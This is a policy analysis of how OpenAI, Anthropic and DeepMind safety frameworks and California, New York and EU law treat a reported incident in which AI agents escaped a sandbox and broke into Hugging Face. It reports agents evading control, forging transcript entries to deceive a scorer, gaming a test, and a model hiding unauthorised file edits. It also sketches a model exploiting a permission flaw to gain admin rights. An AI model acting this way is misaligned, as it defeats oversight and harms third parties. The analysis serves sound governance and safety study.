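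Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that would matter in a real operation. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

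OpenAI anticipated part of what happened in July. When it explained why the High level matters, it warned that a model might bypass sandboxes or monitoring. If the model could also act for long periods without direction, it could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. But the warning does not set a threshold, and the framework has no level for sandbox escape itself.

Replication has no level either. OpenAI lists it as a "research category", an area it studies because it might later need thresholds. An earlier version of the framework tracked autonomy as a full category, but in 2025 OpenAI decided that its account of how replication would cause severe harm was not mature enough for that. OpenAI defines replication as an agent surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without using any ability that the framework tracks elsewhere. This definition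 seems to exclude agents that spread by hacking, as those in Air and colleagues' experiments did, although the cybersecurity thresholds might cover them.

One of OpenAI's five conditions for tracking an ability is that somebody can build an evaluation for it. This gives planned tests priority, because an ability that nobody knows how to test can't have a threshold, however clearly agents have shown it in practice.

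The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None covers hacking or replication. The original 2023 policy had a replication threshold, but a year later Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint", which called for more testing without automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that replication abilities at the level it first considered did not need those safeguards. The current list no longer includes the checkpoint either.

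The misalignment threshold is the one relevant to loss of control, and it depends partly on how people use the model. A model crosses it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for acting on its own and subterfuge. Together these must make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raised the odds of a global catastrophe. If staff gave a model more access, it could therefore cross this threshold without becoming more skilled.

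The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a more direct test of whether a model could escape control. It includes an exploratory level for what the company calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches this level when it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company checks for dangerous abilities with planned "early warning" evaluations, which should raise an alert before a model reaches the level.

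### What can show that a model has reached a threshold

OpenAI uses two kinds of planned assessment. For automated tests, it sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and can include attacks by human experts or evaluations by outside organisations. Staff report the automated results, and any observations that affect how to interpret them, to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders.

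OpenAI's framework bases the final judgement on the "totality of available evidence", which is broad enough to include an incident. But its only example of such evidence is information about how sound the test methods were, so OpenAI probably meant evidence that helps interpret a test score, not evidence from outside the tests.

The framework mentions escape attempts elsewhere, in a table on safeguards against misaligned models. The table lists "trying to escape a container" as evidence against a claim that the model follows instructions. OpenAI thus classed an escape attempt as evidence of propensity more than a year before the July attack, much as supporters of the second view do now.

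The same table describes a planned test of the skill itself, a "canary evaluation" in which a model tries to bypass a version of OpenAI's security controls that is deliberately easier to defeat. If the model fails, OpenAI can be more confident in the real controls. An agent that gets past the real controls has in effect passed a harder version of this test, so it would be odd to ignore that result while treating failure on the easier version as evidence about capability.

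OpenAI also accepts forecasts as evidence. Its framework requires extra safeguards for models that the company expects to reach the Critical level, as well as for those that already have. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out that level, and more than three weeks later it concluded that the model had reached it.

Anthropic's policy has moved further from fixed tests. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the original version defined capability levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put the matching safeguards in place in time. That version also required evaluations to be set in advance. Anthropic dropped that requirement in October 2024, explaining that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or trigger safeguards too early. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

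Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues from all the evidence it has considered, including evaluations of capability and alignment and, "as appropriate", other evidence. Incidents clearly qualify as other evidence, as does staff experience, which Anthropic had already used to judge whether Mythos Preview could speed up AI research.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold it used at the time, but acknowledged that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Subjective assessments make such conclusions harder to check. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable new models, so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

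### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic gave the clearest example of a developer acting without a test score when it announced, in an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, that it had met its research threshold. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic's policy explicitly allows a model to cross the threshold in either of two ways. The first is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase.

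Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers would normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, which is equivalent to scaling up ninefold. Twice that rate of progress would be

9 × 9 = 81

times in a single year, not 18 times. Anthropic makes the comparison with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It also decided in July that AI's help would not count if it merely offset a slowdown from other causes. A company could therefore get a great deal of research done by AI and still be below the threshold.

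A doubling could take a long time to observe, and by then the acceleration might be well under way. One of the two forms of OpenAI's Critical level for AI research has the same problem. A model meets it if a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and this pace continues for several months. That evidence also comes from outside any test. The other form, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning.

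Anthropic's decision to act on what it expects to happen is weak support for treating incidents as proof of hacking ability. Anthropic has to rely on judgement about how fast a whole field is progressing, because no single test could measure that, but it can test directly whether a model can find a flaw in a browser. The decision does make it hard for Anthropic to object in principle to acting on incidents that have already happened.

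Crossing Anthropic's threshold also has milder consequences than reaching Critical at OpenAI, because it doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic must seek an outside review if the public version of its Risk Report leaves out information needed to judge the risk. It must delay development only in certain circumstances, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. A company can more easily accept a forecast as sufficient evidence when the main consequence is extra scrutiny rather than a halt to development.

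### One bypass under each framework

Suppose a developer asks an unreleased model to make a program run faster, and a much faster version is in a folder that the model has no permission to open. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in the permission system, makes itself an administrator, copies the faster program and submits it. Nobody meant to test whether the model could defeat an access control, but a reviewer notices the next morning that it did.

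OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also covers a model for internal use if the model is an agent that substantially advances what AI can do. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. OpenAI can also apply the framework during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could cause severe harm before release.

If OpenAI's framework applies, the bypass is some evidence that the model has reached High in cybersecurity, because finding and exploiting unknown flaws is part of that level. One flaw in one permission system would not be enough for a Critical rating. If OpenAI already rates the model High, its safeguards must also work even if staff have discovered that the model is able or inclined to undermine them, and the bypass might reveal both.

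It is less clear that the advisory group would hear about the incident. Staff must report observations that affect how the capability tests are interpreted, but the incident happened in a coding test that was not measuring hacking. A careful employee would report it anyway. If the model's scores on the official cybersecurity tests are low, the group may conclude that the model has not reached High and recommend nothing further, or it may order a deep dive.

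There is also no deadline. OpenAI can ask the group to hurry when a change in its understanding of a model calls for an urgent response, but it doesn't have to. If the model had already been on sale, the bypass would not be among the listed reasons for a new capability assessment. But OpenAI must review its safeguards when there is evidence that one has failed, so after a bypass it is more clearly obliged to examine the safeguard than the model's capability.

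Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold, but the bypass could count towards its misalignment threshold, especially if the agent hid what it had done, since the wording of that threshold includes subterfuge. Its importance would also depend on what access the model had in its ordinary work. An experimental model that only a few researchers used would probably stay below the threshold, but the same behaviour would be much more worrying in a model that wrote most of the company's code.

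Under its policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when the model bypasses a test, and the policy sets no limit on how long the company may take to make it.

Otherwise, Anthropic would not disclose the bypass until its next Risk Report. It publishes one every three to six months, and each report covers its models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. If the bypass happened the day after that date, the public might not read about it for about seven months. If Anthropic used the model only internally and did not consider it significantly riskier than earlier ones, the report would not have to cover it.

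Under Google DeepMind's framework, the strength of the evidence would depend largely on whether the model hid what it did. Bypassing a permission limit would be weak evidence that a model could undermine human control if the bypass was visible in the logs, and much stronger evidence if the model then removed the traces.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant threshold | High in cybersecurity | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
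| Can the bypass count as evidence? | Yes, as part of the "totality" | Yes, as "other evidence" |
| Does it require a new assessment? | No rule | Only if Anthropic determines that the risk is significantly greater |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Deadline | None | 30 days after that determination |

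The people who decide are all inside the companies. At OpenAI, the company's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can act without it, although the board can reverse their decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and, according to OpenAI, also oversaw the company's review of the July attack. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision on a Risk Report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of it afterwards. The board and the Trust must approve the report if the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its own risks with those that other developers create.

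### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives two reasons for tightening the company's rules: the attack on Hugging Face and, "separately", early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI also used the word "separately" in its account of the attack eight days later.

The separation is accurate, since Astra took no part in the attack. It also matters because, under the framework, a Critical rating brings obligations and an incident does not. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the company had not given that rating to the research model behind most of the attack. Yet OpenAI described the systems its agents had broken into as hardened.

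In response to the attack, OpenAI first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements.

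OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The requirement would have covered the evaluation that led to the attack. Detectors first inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, then pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

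OpenAI set stricter rules for Astra because of its possible Critical rating. After August 7, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including outside training and evaluation. It also applied its strictest security requirements to all work involving Astra and to other cybersecurity work. The difference between the rules for Astra and those for other models has since narrowed. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

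The new alarm rule is perhaps the most direct response to what went wrong. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

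In June, staff traced a security alert to the evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop. Under the new rule, tracing an alert to its source would not be a reason to continue, because the alert would still be genuine. If everyone met the targets, a run would stop within about an hour of the first sign of trouble. The July break-in took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's rule still depends on people acting quickly, but the company says it eventually wants the most severe alarms to stop a run automatically. It has also been writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

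Other changes concern the models' behaviour. OpenAI is rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from agents that lack the authority to give them. In other exercises, a model must keep to its original task and permissions after it comes across exposed credentials or a persuasive fellow agent. Both kinds of exercise closely match what agents did in July. If the training works, it will make the models less inclined to attack without reducing their ability to do so.

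OpenAI has also started to give incidents a more formal role. On September 16 it disclosed six more and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, of the kind regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines for safety cases cover investigating misalignment incidents.

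OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices. It had conceded in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Most of the changes it made after the attack support that, because they went well beyond what the 2025 text required after an incident.

### Fixed tests or judgement

A good argument for tying thresholds to planned tests is that the results can be compared between models. OpenAI could give Sol and Astra the same tasks and see that Astra was much better at turning known flaws into working attacks. Nobody can make that comparison from incidents, because the agents had different opportunities and met different barriers.

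Counting incidents towards a rating could also punish developers for looking. Suppose two companies have the same model, and agents defeat an access control in five of 10,000 runs at each. One company reviews every run and finds all five cases. The other reviews a random 1% of its runs, so its chance of finding even one is only about

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

If each circumvention a company found could lead to a higher rating and an expensive halt, a careful company would have a reason to review fewer runs. It would bear the expense of halting while a careless competitor probably carried on.

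Fixed tests also make it harder for a company to avoid an inconvenient conclusion. A rating can delay a valuable product, and the people who decide it work for the company that would lose money. If the company has published the test and its threshold score, outsiders can see when it ignores the result. OpenAI's use of holistic judgement weakens this protection because judgement can lower an estimate as well as raise it. In a related criticism, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

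Judgement also depends on who exercises it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. A published score would mean the same thing with or without the team.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported on its first year under its policy. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it thought better, and left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It considered the risk from all this minimal. Outsiders could recognise these as lapses because the policy had specified a schedule and named the tasks. A comparable lapse would be much harder to identify under a policy that asks for a strong argument.

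But the same episode is evidence against fixed tests. Anthropic changed the tasks because it had found better ones, and within a year of publishing its policy it had to choose between following the policy as written and measuring the ability well. Tests also become too easy, as when Mythos Preview passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability. Cheating can also ruin a test, as it ruined METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

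The most serious objection to counting only test scores as evidence is that people write tests for the dangers they have thought of. No score on ExploitGym could have shown that hundreds of agents would pool their discoveries and break into a company. A framework that counted only such scores would have required OpenAI to ignore the best evidence it had about what its agents could do together.

A developer can keep most of the advantages of fixed tests if it uses incidents to decide what to test next but bases the rating only on test results. In the hypothetical case, the bypass would require the developer to design a test of whether the model can defeat similar controls, run it by a set date and publish the result. The bypass alone would not give the model a High rating. The careful company in the earlier example would then have to run an extra test rather than halt, so it would have less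 reason to stop looking for such incidents.

To resist pressure, a rule for using these incidents as evidence should let them raise a capability estimate but never lower it. The developer should also decide in advance which barriers are serious enough that circumventing them requires a test. OpenAI's framework already allows the Safety Advisory Group to order a deep dive, but it doesn't specify which incidents require one or set a deadline for the group to have the answer.

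## When laws require an incident during testing to be reported

Under its own safety framework, a developer decides how much an incident matters. Laws could limit that discretion. California has had a law on the most advanced AI models since January 2026, a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union has its AI Act. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while California's law was in force, and a state official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

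### California's four kinds of incident

California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, gives four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
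2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

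The list of reportable incidents does not include the discovery of a new ability. This is odd, because the legislature said one reason for incident reporting was to let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge". If an agent under test openly defeats every barrier its developer has built and hurts nobody, it has shown such a capability, but the developer does not have to report it.

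According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the third kind of incident was broader until late amendments added the condition about death or injury. Without that condition, OpenAI would have had to consider whether it had lost control of its agents in July.

### Deception outside a test of deception

The fourth kind of incident is the only one that can be reportable without any harm, and the only one for which test conditions matter. If an agent kills somebody during an evaluation, the developer has to report it whatever the evaluation was for. The exclusion for deception is sensible in itself, since evaluators often try to provoke deception to measure it.

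People disagree about what the exclusion covers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as covering the evaluation OpenAI was running in July. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say it arguably doesn't, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking on a specific task, not an attack on a real company.

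The narrower reading fits the wording better. "This behavior" refers to the use of deceptive techniques, but ExploitGym measures whether an agent can exploit a given weakness. If the law excluded every evaluation, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would be unnecessary.

On this reading, the exclusion depends on what the evaluators were trying to provoke, not on how artificial the setting was or what the model believed about it. The law therefore still covers deception that nobody planned to test for. A developer could try to avoid this by describing its tests more broadly, for instance as designed to elicit any kind of misbehaviour, and the law sets no standard for how specific the design must be.

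### Whether the July attack was reportable

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators partly answered this in August by describing false entries in some transcripts, but the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer.

The scorer was OpenAI's, so a lawyer could call this deception against the developer. It is less clear whether a scorer is one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The agents expected it to check their records for forbidden methods, as a monitor would, but it didn't. The law doesn't specify whether deceiving a program counts if the agents only believed it was monitoring them.

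Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the law lists as routes to catastrophe. OpenAI itself said the agents had shown they could attack hardened systems.

The wording also requires that the deception of the developer itself demonstrate the increased risk, but the investigators saw only small and obvious tests of false entries. The alarming part of the incident was the break-in, which was mainly an attack on someone other than the developer.

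All the conditions must hold at once, which makes the rule stricter than it looks. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks there is a 70% chance that the agents deceived the developer in the required sense, a 70% chance that the exclusion doesn't apply, and a 70% chance that the incident demonstrated increased risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the company has to report is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

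The lawyer could think each condition probably met and still conclude that the incident is probably not reportable.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before the investigators described the false entries. Their findings strengthen the case for deception but add little evidence that the condition about risk was met, so his conclusion is still defensible.

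A less dramatic case fits the wording better. While Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for their own work, it edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the record of changes. It therefore concealed its actions from the developer, and did so outside any evaluation. Whether the incident had to be reported would depend mainly on whether it demonstrated enough additional risk.

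The risk condition is also where the three views of circumvention differ. Someone who thinks the July attack demonstrated a dangerous ability can more easily argue that it demonstrated increased risk than someone who blames a faulty test. The developer has to decide whether it did before the state has received any evidence. But as Arnold and Llerena point out, reports are meant to supply the information needed to settle such questions.

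### What a report would contain

California would not have learned much from a report. The law requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI learned of the break-in on July 20, so its deadline would have been August 4, but it published a fuller account on July 21. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will get only anonymised, aggregated information, in annual reports that begin in 2027.

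The state could also learn of an unexpected ability from developers' risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Their frameworks must also describe how they assess the risk of a model circumventing oversight. A large developer that breaks its own framework, or fails to report a critical safety incident, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must share risk assessments without having to meet a minimum standard, they have a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

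The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on August 21 OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would cover some attempts that failed. The proposal would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the attack that OpenAI discovered on July 19, because the agents had broken into OpenAI's own cluster.

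Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in areas such as hacking, and failures of safety or security. Such a rule would not depend on proof of deception, and it would come close to requiring reports of capability signals. It would also produce many more reports, so they recommend longer deadlines for incidents that need no emergency response.

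### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of incident as SB 53 and has the same exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception. The July attack would therefore raise the same questions in New York. Arnold and Llerena report that an Illinois law, SB 315, also uses the same definition of an incident.

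New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't gain time by putting off a formal decision, though Anthropic's own 30-day deadline does allow that kind of delay. New York can also fine a large developer up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

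### Serious incidents and near misses in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

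The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers two days to make a first report if a model has helped to disrupt critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They have ten days for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. A breach can therefore be reportable even if it injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion.

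The code also mentions near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers have to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable. If something seriously undermines that explanation, they must update their report on the model and reassess its risks. The code's examples of this include a serious incident or near miss involving the same model or a similar one.

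The reference to similar models could be important for the July attack. OpenAI never put the research model on the market, but it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell. If the two are similar in the code's sense, what the research model did could require a new assessment of Sol. Neither American law has an equivalent rule. The developer still makes the first judgement about whether its earlier explanation holds.

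| | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Can an incident count without injury or catastrophic damage? | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | Yes, for example a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Do test conditions matter? | Only for deception that the test was designed to elicit | Disputed, because the AI Act exempts research |
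| Normal deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Can it trigger a new risk assessment? | No specific rule | Yes, including after a near miss |

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the office documents, but that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

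*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Mission Local mentions one possible case, separate from the July attack, in which agents that a Reuters report linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

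The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption covers the incidents, since both companies' models were being tested when they attacked. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption is easier to apply to OpenAI's research model than to Sol. Sol's system card predates the break-in at Hugging Face by two days, so at least some of the agents may have been running on a model already on the market. The Act also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but that provision concerns deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and it is unclear whether a laboratory test counts as real-world testing when an agent escapes.

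A broad reading of the exemption would exclude many of the incidents that reveal most about new abilities, because developers run their most capable models internally before release, sometimes with the safeguards off. A narrow reading could discourage companies from looking for incidents, but the Commission could reduce this effect by penalising poor containment or late reporting rather than the discovery itself.

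### A severity scale for loss of control

Two proposals avoid the question of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The first is a scale from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. It runs from Level 0, where AI systems operate normally, to Level 5, where the mechanisms for controlling them are fundamentally compromised. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the summer's incidents at Level 2.

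IST distinguishes indicators, kinds of behaviour that would be worrying if they occurred, from indications, documented cases of them. Incidents reach Level 2 when they move from a test environment to real systems and several indications point to the same indicator. IST found the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition, in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI. It considers UK AISI's case the most worrying because the agent also deceived and manipulated people.

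The scale has practical advantages over the American laws. Nobody has to prove that an agent deceived its developer, and an incident can count before anyone is hurt. Its ratings also don't depend on whether the evaluators meant to provoke the behaviour.

But it would be a mistake to use the level as a capability rating. IST gives OpenAI's incident and Anthropic's the same level, although only OpenAI's agents had a barrier to break through. The shared level is reasonable for a warning system, because an unskilled intruder can seriously harm a badly secured company.

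IST also asks whether the similar incidents at two developers mean that their models have crossed a shared capability threshold. According to its own analysis, the testers in every case had disabled some safety classifiers, lacked real-time monitoring and left some path to the internet. These shared conditions could produce similar incidents even if the models differed considerably in ability.

### METR's plan for investigations

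METR's proposal addresses why a model acted as it did in an incident, which a severity scale does not cover. METR's *Updates* dates the plan to July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes it, AI companies would keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

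The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would also test whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

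This requires far more access than a law like SB 53 provides. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a narrower one to come first to establish the basic facts.

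The plan concerns propensity, but it would also improve estimates of capability, because investigators who can rerun a model can count its attempts and successes separately. They can't get those counts from a short report to a state agency.

METR has a stake in the proposal, since it carries out such investigations and has raised money partly to do more of them. The proposal may still be sound, but that stake is a reason for somebody other than METR or the developer to choose which incidents qualify. IST's scale could help with that choice, but used alone it might miss an important escape that never reached a real system.

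The investigation that OpenAI allowed in August fell well short of the plan, because METR and Redwood Research could neither run the research model nor examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. IST reports that a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, but investigators can't learn from records how often the same model would attack again. To find out, they would need a copy of the model they could run, which a developer would have to keep and protect from theft.
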